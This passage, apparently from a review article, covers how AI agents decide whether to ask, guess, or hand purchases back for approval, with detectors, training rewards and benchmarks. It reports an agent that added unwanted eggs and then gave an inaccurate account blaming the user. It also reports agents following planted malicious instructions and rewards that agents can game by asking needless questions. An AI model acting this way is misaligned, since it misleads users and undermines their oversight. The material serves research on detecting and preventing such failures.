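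Under these rules, an agent can choose a file name without asking but should be much more careful about replacing a file. The rules don't specify how sure the agent has to be or how large a loss justifies asking, so two agents could follow them and still treat the same order differently.

A developer can instead list the critical actions by hand. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) does this for InferAct, an early system that checks an agent's work just before a critical action. In the WebShop store, the critical action is clicking "Buy Now". In a simulated household, the critical actions are cleaning, heating and cooling objects, and declaring the task complete.

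When the agent attempts one of these actions, InferAct uses a language model to infer what task the agent seems to be doing from its actions and observations so far. The model then judges whether completing that task would also fulfil the user's instruction. In one example, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, but the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the difference, which the other methods in the example missed. It would then alert the user, who would decide what to do.

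Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on shopping, household tasks and question answering, with three language models that are now long out of date. They measured *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 score for catching wrong actions and the F1 score for letting right ones through. InferAct did best in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, but its results on WebShop, the shopping task, were modest. It scored 0.57 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.62 with Llama 3 70B, while the best alternatives scored 0.54 and 0.49.

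They also tested how much InferAct could reduce the user's checking. GPT-4 Turbo simulated the user, with access to the right answers, and could check no more than half of the tasks. In WebShop, the shopping agent's success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.7% after three rounds of written feedback. It reached 57.0% when the simulated user checked every task, so InferAct achieved about two-thirds of that improvement with at most half of the checks.

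InferAct assumes that the instruction is clear, and it tests whether a purchase fulfils the request but not whether the request covers everything in the purchase. Buying a grey bench with metal legs passes because it fulfils a request for a bench. Buying ground coffee likewise fulfils "order more coffee". Taken strictly, the test would even pass the 72 eggs that Matt Smith's agent put in his cart, because a cart with everything on the list plus the eggs still fulfils the list. AP2's item limits would reject that order if the user had signed the original list, since every item has to match a line on it.

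### Detecting actions that leave the task

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that checks every action without needing a list of critical ones. An action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards completing the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful step can still be aligned.

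To test detectors, the researchers collected 558 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and had three people label each of the 2,264 actions. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment, 210 caused harm without an attack, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. Agents rarely make harmful mistakes unprompted, so the researchers created more by inserting unwanted subgoals, such as deleting a file, into otherwise normal runs.

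The DeAction detector first makes a quick check and lets clearly suitable actions through. For any other action, a language model looks for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the user's goal. If the action seems wrong, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which proposes another action without involving the user.

The table shows results with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the strongest of the four models tested. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the detector caught.

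| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% |

InferAct's precision with the other models was 47% to 51%, so about half of its alarms were false. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InferAct because Fang and colleagues designed it for a few critical actions, and Ning and colleagues adapted it to judge every action.

In live tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction also reduced the success rate of attacks from 60% to 6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%. Across the three agents tested, it flagged 16% of steps, and the agents corrected 78% of those after feedback. The checks took up about a quarter of each step's time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

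Like InferAct, DeAction can miss a wrong guess about an open endpoint. If the user doesn't name a folder, saving a report in the wrong one is still a reasonable step towards saving the report, so the action can count as aligned. Ning and colleagues found that planted instructions were the easiest to detect, because they leave explicit traces on the screen, but a guessed folder leaves no such trace. Besides deciding which actions need approval, the agent therefore has to find the details it guessed.

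### What Visa's shopping test measured

The Visa test, in which shopping agents failed nearly half the time, shows how hard it can be to separate these problems. As Roberts describes it, Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper, with a list of requirements. For the television, these included compatibility with a child's games console, a 30-day return period and Dolby Vision, a picture format. The shopper volunteered only some of the requirements, so the shopping agent had to ask about the rest within a reasonable time. It succeeded if it bought a product that met the shopper's needs.

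Overall, the agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best, which ran on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, both reached 82%. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Roberts reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but these percentages fit 45 trips, which suggests 15 for each product. If so, the Claude agent made only three fewer successful purchases than each of the leaders, a difference that could easily be chance. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

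The test was about incomplete requests, but its 43% failure rate doesn't measure how often they caused the failure. Some agents bought the wrong product, and others suggested nothing suitable. An agent may buy a television without Dolby Vision because it never asked, because it asked and forgot the answer, or because it misread the product page. Visa's published success rates combine all these cases.

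Giving the same agents the shopper's full list at the start would help separate failures caused by missing information from those caused by poor searching and choosing. If an agent then succeeded on 80% of trips instead of 57%, missing information would account for roughly 23 percentage points of failure, and poor searching and choosing for the other 20. Approval at checkout could catch some failures of either kind, but only if the page showed the relevant detail. For example, a shopper who saw only the brand and price couldn't tell that the product lacked Dolby Vision.

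### Whether people check what they approve

Approval works only if people notice mistakes, and the egg order suggests they may not. Smith checked out the cart himself and still paid for the eggs. When he asked for an explanation, the agent referred to "the cart you checked out", according to the exchange Landymore reports. This is one person's account, but the mistake is easy to understand because an extra item doesn't stand out in a full grocery cart.

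In the earlier example of overwriting a report, the user has to catch at least 70% of the agent's wrong guesses for leaving the final step to them to be better than asking. Asking is therefore better if the user approves everything, since they would catch none of the wrong guesses.

People also tire of approving actions. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and interrupting when something looked wrong. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is too late to interrupt the drone after it has dropped the parcel.

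A more accurate agent may make this worse. If it is right 95% of the time, the user sees 19 good orders for each bad one, and at 99.5% they see 199. With each good order, the user learns that approving without reading is harmless, so they may be least attentive when the bad one arrives.

False alarms have a similar effect. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, 44% of the actions were misaligned, far more than in normal use. Their figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of sound actions and InferAct about 44%. If only 20 of every 1,000 actions were misaligned, DeAction would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag 67 sound actions, while InferAct would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 427. DeAction sends its alarms to the agent, so the false ones mostly waste computing time, but a user who had to deal with all of them would soon stop reading them.

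Fang and colleagues modeled part of this problem by letting false alarms use up the simulated user's checks first. But the simulated user had the right answer and did not become less attentive over time, so the results probably overstate how much a real person would catch.

### Showing what the agent filled in

An agent can make approval easier by showing the user only the details it supplied. For the coffee, the screen could read: "You asked for coffee. The agent chose ground, house blend, two 1 kg bags, $44." The user then has only a few details to check, including "ground." For the groceries, it could read: "Not on your list: 4 cartons of eggs (72 eggs)." If each line takes three seconds to check, a 30-line cart would take a few seconds to review instead of a minute and a half.

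The agent shouldn't be the only source of this summary. Smith's agent couldn't explain why it had added eggs. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list, but the list had no such line. If it had been asked to list its additions before checkout, it might well have left out the eggs because it had wrongly attributed them to the list. Ordinary code can compare the actual cart with a typed list. If the list is a photo, a model has to transcribe it and may make the same mistake, so the user should confirm the typed version first.

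The summary also has to include anything that conflicts with the request. If the user asked for whole beans and the agent selected ground coffee, a summary that listed only the details the agent filled in would hide the error, because the user had already specified the form of the coffee. The safest design is probably to put additions and conflicts at the top and the full order underneath.

When getting a detail wrong could cause a large loss, the agent can ask the user to choose between options instead of approving one. A user can press "Approve" without reading, but has to read something to choose between "whole bean" and "ground". Choosing takes the user more effort, so the agent should ask for it sparingly.

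The agent can also ask for approval less often. A user could sign advance limits for their usual coffee and approve anything else individually. They would then see a request only for something unusual, such as a new product or a higher price, and would have more reason to read it. AP2's "unresolved constraint" error allows for this, since it turns a purchase under advance limits into one that the user has to approve. A shop could also hold each order for ten minutes before sending it to give the user time to cancel.

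### Who bears the loss in a dispute

AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw, but the specification leaves it to others to decide who pays for a wrong order. In the coffee example, that evidence would help the merchant, because the user signed a list that included ground coffee. The user would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy, as Target's terms already require for mistakes by shopping agents.

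Without a signed record of the task, it may be hard to establish even what went wrong. In Fortune's shirt example, the shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final purchase across all the companies involved.

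## Training agents to make the choice

Most of the methods described so far leave the model unchanged and add something around it, such as a threshold, a second agent or an approval screen. Developers can also train the model itself to ask only when a question is worth the user's time. They mostly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on how the program scores its attempts.

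### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Agents usually earn their reward by completing the task. Suppose an agent has to save a report without knowing which folder to use, and it guesses right in seven attempts out of ten. Those seven attempts score as well as if the agent had asked, and training reinforces everything the agent did in them, including the guess. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH*, a benchmark from Scale AI, that standard coding benchmarks have the same weakness of scoring a correct guess as highly as asking.

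A completion reward can still favour asking. If someone answered the agent's questions during training and 98% of answers led to the right folder, asking would score 0.98 on average and guessing only 0.7. But standard benchmarks supply complete instructions, so the agent has nothing to ask about. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that stops to ask scores zero. If the right folder is the same in every training task, the agent can memorise it instead of asking.

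Chatbots learn partly from human raters, who usually compare possible replies to a message. The model learns to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often guess what the user meant. Raters judge only the next reply, so they may prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question that leaves the work undone.

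*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants code to split a text file into words. One reply contained a finished program that assumed the user wanted lower-case text with common words removed. The other asked about the user's preferences first. A reward for helpfulness favoured the first reply, while a reward for correct code gave both zero, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply contained no program.

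Showing a model examples of good clarifying questions may not teach it to ask them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small models to imitate conversations that included such questions. The models then gave better answers to questions about financial tables but never asked for clarification, even when the request was ambiguous.

### Judging a reply by the turns that follow

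Zhang and colleagues judge a model's question by simulating the conversation that follows. Several simulated users answer the question according to what each of them meant, and the model replies again. The question's score is the share of users who then get the right answer, while a direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately. If six users in ten want the report in one folder and four want it in another, a good question scores close to 100% and the best guess scores 60%. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage unnecessary questions.

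The test used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and factual questions that people had typed into Google. The versions compared in the table always asked one question before answering. The F1 score here measures how well the answers matched what the different users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Adding preferences about single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
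| Adding preferences about the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, below the 32.8 it scored by always asking. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

The rule for ties also gives almost no weight to the effort of answering questions. It favors a question that satisfies even one more user in a hundred, although the other 99 have to answer it too.

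*CollabLLM* uses a reward that covers more of the later conversation and some of the user's effort. For each possible reply, a program simulates the next few turns, with a language model playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each score combines task success with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. In the text-file example, the question earned a clearly higher reward because the simulated user's answers led to a correct program. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the computing required.

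Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. In simulated conversations about hard maths problems, the trained model got 16.5% right, compared with 11.0% before training and 12.5% when a prompt told the untrained model to ask questions. On coding problems, it got 13.0% right, compared with 9.3% before training and 11.0% with the prompt.

Training the model to ask for clarification also made it ask more often on other tasks, including when it didn't need to. After training on coding help alone, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test, up from 16.3%, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

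*CollabLLM* is unusual in testing its model with real people. In a study of 201 participants writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was 15.6% faster than the model prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the trained assistant had asked for information they had already given. Participants had to take at least eight turns, so the time saved may not carry over to a task that needs one question about a folder.

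### Rewarding information about the goal

A question can also earn a reward for what the agent learns from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a small model whose only job is to ask questions while another agent does the work. During training, the program knows the user's real goal. It compares the probability that the model gives this goal before and after each question and answer:

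R = (1/n) × [log P(goal after the answer) − log P(goal before the question)]

Here n is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the description of the goal. If the goal is a single token, such as a folder name, and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is 0.69. If the agent asks nothing, the reward is zero. A needless question can earn a negative reward because the extra text may distract the model. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, the reward is −0.12.

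The simulated user gives a detail only in reply to a specific and relevant question. If it revealed the whole goal whenever the model asked "Can you tell me more?", the model would earn a high reward for vague questions.

The researchers trained a questioner with 1.7 billion parameters on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the results for the questioner paired with an agent based on Qwen3-8B.

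| Questioner | Average success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Before training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained only on the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the rise in the goal's probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The fourth version shows why the subtraction matters. Without it, the model earns a high reward whenever the goal was already obvious, even if the question didn't help. With the full reward, the questioner raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gains are small in absolute terms, since three percentage points on the airline tasks is one or two tasks, but the fall in the number of questions is more impressive.

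The model in training also supplies the probabilities for the reward, so the measure changes as the model learns. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model. They also add a separate reward for when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request.

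After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked clarifying questions on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests in the financial test and 26.0% of the clear ones. The F1 score of its answers rose from 0.581 after imitation alone to 0.795. Only 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask questions on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. Even a low rate of needless questions can annoy users if most of their instructions are clear.

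As in the earlier parcel example, a reward based on information also ignores how much harm each mistake would do.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question only if it improves the result. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time does.

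During training, the program picks one point in a task and runs the rest of the task from there several times. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the average result with it minus the average result without it.

If an agent would pick the right folder 70% of the time by guessing and 98% of the time after asking, the question raises its success rate by 28 percentage points. If the agent then learns to check where earlier reports are stored and picks the right folder 97% of the time without asking, the same question adds only one point and is probably not worth the interruption. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring the value of questions as the agent improves. This is in effect the value of information, which agents in earlier methods had to estimate.

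In results from October 2026, this method gave Qwen3-4B the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its lead over the best alternative reached 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test. In all six comparisons, updating the estimates during training gave higher average scores than fixing them at the start.

The method needs an environment that can return to the same moment with the same hidden goal, which is easy in a simulated shop but not with a real customer. The agent also learns only about losses that the environment includes in the result. If a test penalizes overwriting the only copy of a report no more than using the wrong folder, the agent has no reason to treat them differently.

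### Rewarding questions that find real gaps

Elfeki and colleagues used a simpler signal, based on whether each question asks about a known gap. Each of their tasks has several planted gaps, and when the agent asks about one, a fixed language model supplies the missing fact. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, separately on software tasks and on SQL tasks, which require writing a database query to answer a question. Each experiment used 120 training tasks and 30 held-out tasks.

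The agent gains 0.3 for each question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered. At the end it also gains the share of the gaps that it found. If it asks five questions about a task with four gaps and three of them hit different gaps, its reward is

3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45

The researchers split the reward up in this way because Ask-F1, the measure they wanted to improve, gives the agent too little feedback during a task. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps they resolved. *HiL Bench*, a copy of the paper on Scale AI's website, gives these results for the held-out tasks:

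| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| SQL | pass@3 | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software | pass@3 | 1% | – | 7% |

When an agent was tested on one kind of task after training on the other, its Ask-F1 rose a little under half as much as it did with training on the tested kind. This is good evidence that part of the skill is general, because knowing which database columns tend to be confusing wouldn't help with a software bug. But both sets of tasks came from the same company, which planted the gaps in the same way and used the same model to answer the agent's questions, so the agent may also have learned what the planted gaps look like.

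Task success improved less clearly. With 30 held-out tasks, success on SQL rose from about three tasks to seven, and the 7% for software tasks equals two tasks. The model still failed most tasks of both kinds.

### How much patience the reward assumes

If a question has a probability h of hitting a new gap, its expected step reward is

0.3h − 0.1(1 − h) = 0.4h − 0.1

This is positive once h exceeds 25%, the point at which three misses cancel out one hit. The reward at the end lowers the threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new gap also adds 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and a question has a positive expected reward once h exceeds about 15%.

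Whether a real user would put up with this depends on how much time the answers save. If each question takes the user a minute, a 25% threshold is right when a useful answer saves four minutes. Other cases need different thresholds. In the earlier example of a report with an unclear folder, an answer saved 2.8 minutes, so the agent should ask only if its question has at least a 36% chance of being useful. When the agent might overwrite the only copy of a report, an answer saved six minutes, so a 17% chance would be enough.

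Users also tend to lose patience, but the reward deducts the same 0.1 for the tenth bad question as for the first. The table shows how this affects an agent facing four gaps.

| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Asks one question, which hits | 0.55 | 40% |
| Asks 20 questions and finds all four gaps | 0.60 | 33% |
| Asks five questions and finds three gaps | 1.45 | 67% |
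| Asks four questions and finds all four gaps | 2.20 | 100% |

An agent that asks 20 questions gets a slightly higher reward than one that asks a single good question, even though its Ask-F1 is lower and most users would find it far more tiresome. The best strategy is still to ask a few precise questions, and training did improve precision. But an agent that can't yet do this can get a higher reward by asking many poor questions. If fewer than about 15% of its questions are on target, it does best to ask nothing.

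The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. That does little harm in this benchmark, because the agent can't find or guess the missing facts and can't pass without them. In ordinary work, the same reward would give an agent no credit for finding the right folder by itself.

The reward also gives every piece of missing information equal weight. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate how strongly each kind of missing information is linked to success, and studies which questions users can answer. A reward based on such estimates could be higher for asking whether to replace a file than for asking what to name it.

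### Training robots to ask

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to ask about requests such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" when the home contains several cups. The robot had to explore the rooms, find the candidates, ask yes-or-no questions about colour, size or location, and then deliver the right one. It had ready-made skills for picking things up and moving around.

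The robot earned rewards for completing the task, for intermediate steps such as reaching the right cup, and for questions that helped identify it. It lost points for each question beyond a set budget and a small amount for every step. Another language model, Llama 3, determined in advance which questions would be useful, using a full description of the home and the identity of the cup the user wanted.

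The table shows success rates in new rooms. The harder tasks had more similar objects than the training tasks, so the robot had to ask more questions.

| Training | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for intermediate steps | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Imitating about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Full reward, including useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

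The robot rewarded only for success never asked anything and never succeeded, so its problem wasn't quite that of the lucky guess. A long task offers so few chances of accidental success that the robot had almost nothing to learn from. The reward for useful questions gave it feedback during the task.

The best robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed on the ordinary tasks, although the question budget was set at the minimum. The request also named the coffee table, so only the object to bring was unclear. The same training could presumably teach a robot to ask which table the user means, but Ramrakhya and colleagues didn't test that.

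More recent robot systems often handle asking separately from training. Yuan and colleagues use a calibrated threshold to decide when their robot asks, and Terashima and colleagues use a fixed rule to choose the question. *CLARA* (2026), which presents a system that asks about vague commands given to models that work with images, recommends making asking part of training and leaves its use on moving robots to future work.

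### Learning the simulated user's habits

All the training methods here use simulated users or prepared answers, because people can't answer questions in many thousands of training runs. As a result, the agent may learn how to get information from one particular program. For example, if the simulated user can always answer, the agent isn't trained to recognize which questions a real customer could answer, or what to do when the customer replies "I don't know".

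Zhang and colleagues simulated users with one model in training and another in testing, so that their results wouldn't depend on the quirks of a single simulator. Both simulators, however, knew the answer each user wanted. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have included hints that a real user couldn't give. Such hints might explain why always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one answer.

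### Asking to collect the reward

An agent can also learn to ask questions that score well but don't help. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a system for questions about images, gives a model 0.5 points if its output ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words. A further reward depends on patterns such as "what" or "which" and on keywords for each type of ambiguity, such as "country". A model could earn much of this reward by asking "Which country?" whenever a request seemed to depend on culture, even if a flag in the picture already showed the answer. A separate component decides whether to ask at all, which limits the problem.

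Rewards based on information are harder to exploit but can have a similar effect. An agent that hasn't yet looked in the reports folder gains information by asking the user where reports go, so it earns a reward for a question it could have answered itself. The comparison in *CLEAT* avoids this if the agent knows how to look, because the runs without the question would then succeed too.

### One rate of asking for every user

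Training usually fixes the penalty for asking a question, but a user who is driving and one who is watching the agent work will want different numbers of questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate versions of their robot, each with a different limit on how many questions it could ask without a penalty. The limits were the minimum number of questions and one, two or four more than that. Versions with higher limits succeeded more often but also asked more questions. A user could choose among such versions, but someone who doesn't want to be asked about cups may still want the robot to ask before it throws something away.

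It would be more flexible to tell the agent the penalty for asking a question at the start of each training task, vary that penalty across tasks, and subtract it from the reward. The agent could then learn to ask less when the penalty is higher. Li and colleagues compare their model with an earlier method, SGP, that has an adjustable penalty of this kind. The penalty should stay separate from the harm a mistake could do, so that the agent still asks an impatient user before overwriting the only copy of a report.

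### Learning when to hand back

None of these training methods treats leaving the final step to the user as a separate choice. The agent either asks or carries on, and the reward depends on the answer or the finished task. An agent that fills a shopping cart and leaves the payment to the user would probably count as having failed.

To teach this choice, developers would need tasks where some mistakes do more harm than others, and a reward that subtracts both that harm and the user's effort. In the earlier overwriting example, guessing loses the user 10 minutes on average, asking loses 5 and handing back the final step loses 2. An agent trained on those losses could learn to hand back the final step without estimating the probabilities.

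Training would also need a simulated user who sometimes approves mistakes, because in that example handing the final step back is better than asking only if the user catches at least 70% of the wrong guesses. An agent trained with a simulated user who catches every wrong guess would learn to hand back the final step even to users who catch far fewer than 70%.

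## Testing agents on incomplete instructions

After training an agent to ask questions, a developer has to check that it asks at the right times. Ordinary benchmarks give complete instructions, so researchers have started deliberately removing details from good instructions and recording what agents do.

### Removing facts and comparing where runs end

Pu and colleagues built the LHAW tasks from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas. A language model splits a clear instruction into facts that someone could remove, and labels each one as a goal, constraint, input or piece of context. It also rates each fact as 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much the task depends on it (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability). The ratings give a priority for removal:

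priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If a task would fail without a folder's name and nothing hints at that name, the priority is 1. If the other files give a fair hint, the priority is 0.5.

The program then deletes one or two facts from the task, and an agent attempts the shortened version several times. Pu and colleagues sort the deletions by the final states of these attempts.

| Class | Result of repeated runs | Number of variants |
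|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the terminal states differ | 94 |
| Benign | Every run reaches the same successful state | 70 |

A deletion can also create a different, complete task. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can do perfectly and still fail the original check. When every run of a variant failed in the same way, Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the deletion had created a new task, and discarded the variant if it had. They chose 285 of the remaining variants to get a planned mix of the three classes.

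Sorting gaps by results is more reliable than asking someone whether a sentence looks vague, but a gap can still be misclassified after only a few runs. Suppose an agent picks the right folder 70% of the time. Over three runs, it has a 34% chance of being right every time, a 3% chance of being wrong every time and a 63% chance of mixed results, so the same gap could end up in any of the three classes.

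One weakness of the method is that it compares only lists of passed and failed checkpoints. If one run saves the report on the desktop and another saves it in an archive, and both places are wrong, the two runs look identical. A test of endpoints therefore has to record where each run saved the file.

### How much agents recovered by asking

To measure how much asking questions helps, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. The user knew the original instruction, answered questions about the deleted facts and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. The table shows pass@3 on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants. The last column gives the rise in pass@3, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions.

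| Model | Full instructions | Facts removed | Facts removed, questions allowed | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The three scores are perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. Half of these variants are also outcome-critical by design, so a fall to about 47% is roughly what one would expect and doesn't show how often incomplete instructions cause failures in ordinary work. The recovery is more informative, because Opus 4.5 still failed 22% of the tasks even though the simulated user could supply every deleted fact.

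Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over all its attempts, or about six for each extra task solved, while GPT-5.2 asked about 484, or 15 for each.

An agent can also have a high gain per question when it rarely asks. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its pass@3 rose by 4.8 percentage points. The ratio doesn't account for the user's time, so it can't be used to judge whether a few more questions would have been worthwhile.

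On SWE-Bench Pro, the models differed more. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, slightly above the 88% it scored with full instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all five. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the complete tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. In a repeat of the experiment with such a model, missing facts would cause nearly all the failures.

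### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 in the prompt about the user's time. The agent passed 39.3% of checkpoints on the MCP-Atlas variants when it couldn't ask questions.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
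| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 56.0% |

When the user was described as a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions, which raised its score by 16.7 percentage points. With no description of the user, it asked 62 more questions and gained another 6.6 points. When the user was described as a waiting supervisor, it asked a further 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. If an executive's time is valuable, the agent was right to ask the executive fewer questions, but whether it asked the right number depends on how much the user loses from each failed checkpoint.

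The agent also considered how much a gap mattered. It asked 0.99 questions per run when a supervisor was waiting and the gap was outcome-critical, but 0.22 when the user was a busy executive and the gap was benign. A sentence about the user's availability therefore seems to be an easy way to adjust how often an agent asks.

### Common faults in the questions

A language model checked the agents' questions on MCP-Atlas for faults. The most common fault was poor quality, mainly because agents combined several questions into one. This fault appeared in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs that included a question, 77% of Sonnet 4.5's and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Combining questions does less harm with a simulated user than with a person, who may answer only some of them.

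Between 35% and 47% of runs with questions had poorly targeted ones. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs and misinterpreted the reply in 30%, while the Gemini models more often asked too little. Across all the models, the judge found that the agent asked too little in 26% of runs with questions, and in 48% of those that failed.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

A program creates LHAW's gaps by cutting facts out of prompts. In HiL-Bench, trained people wrote the gaps, and Elfeki and colleagues placed many of them where an agent finds them only after it starts work. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a set of database questions answered by writing SQL queries. Each task has three to five gaps. Of the 1,131 gaps in total, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

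One database task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining how short a quick stop is. The agent may not notice this gap until it looks at the data and finds only durations. Elfeki and colleagues tested whether exploration mattered by removing Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, leaving only the written task. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%.

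The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. An older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of known gaps. If the question matches a gap, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". This makes results easy to reproduce, but a real colleague would rarely answer so bluntly or precisely.

Elfeki and colleagues included a task only if it passed two checks. Models had to solve it no more than 5% of the time without asking questions. When given all the answers to those questions in advance, at least one model had to solve it nearly 90% of the time.

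### How Ask-F1 works

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, precision and recall:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps with one question each. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. The score is

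2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88 = 14.5%

An ordinary average of the two figures would give this agent a respectable 44%, even though it asks users too many questions. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't score high by asking about everything.

### What HiL-Bench found

The table compares pass@3 when the agent had all the answers from the start with pass@3 when it had to ask for them.

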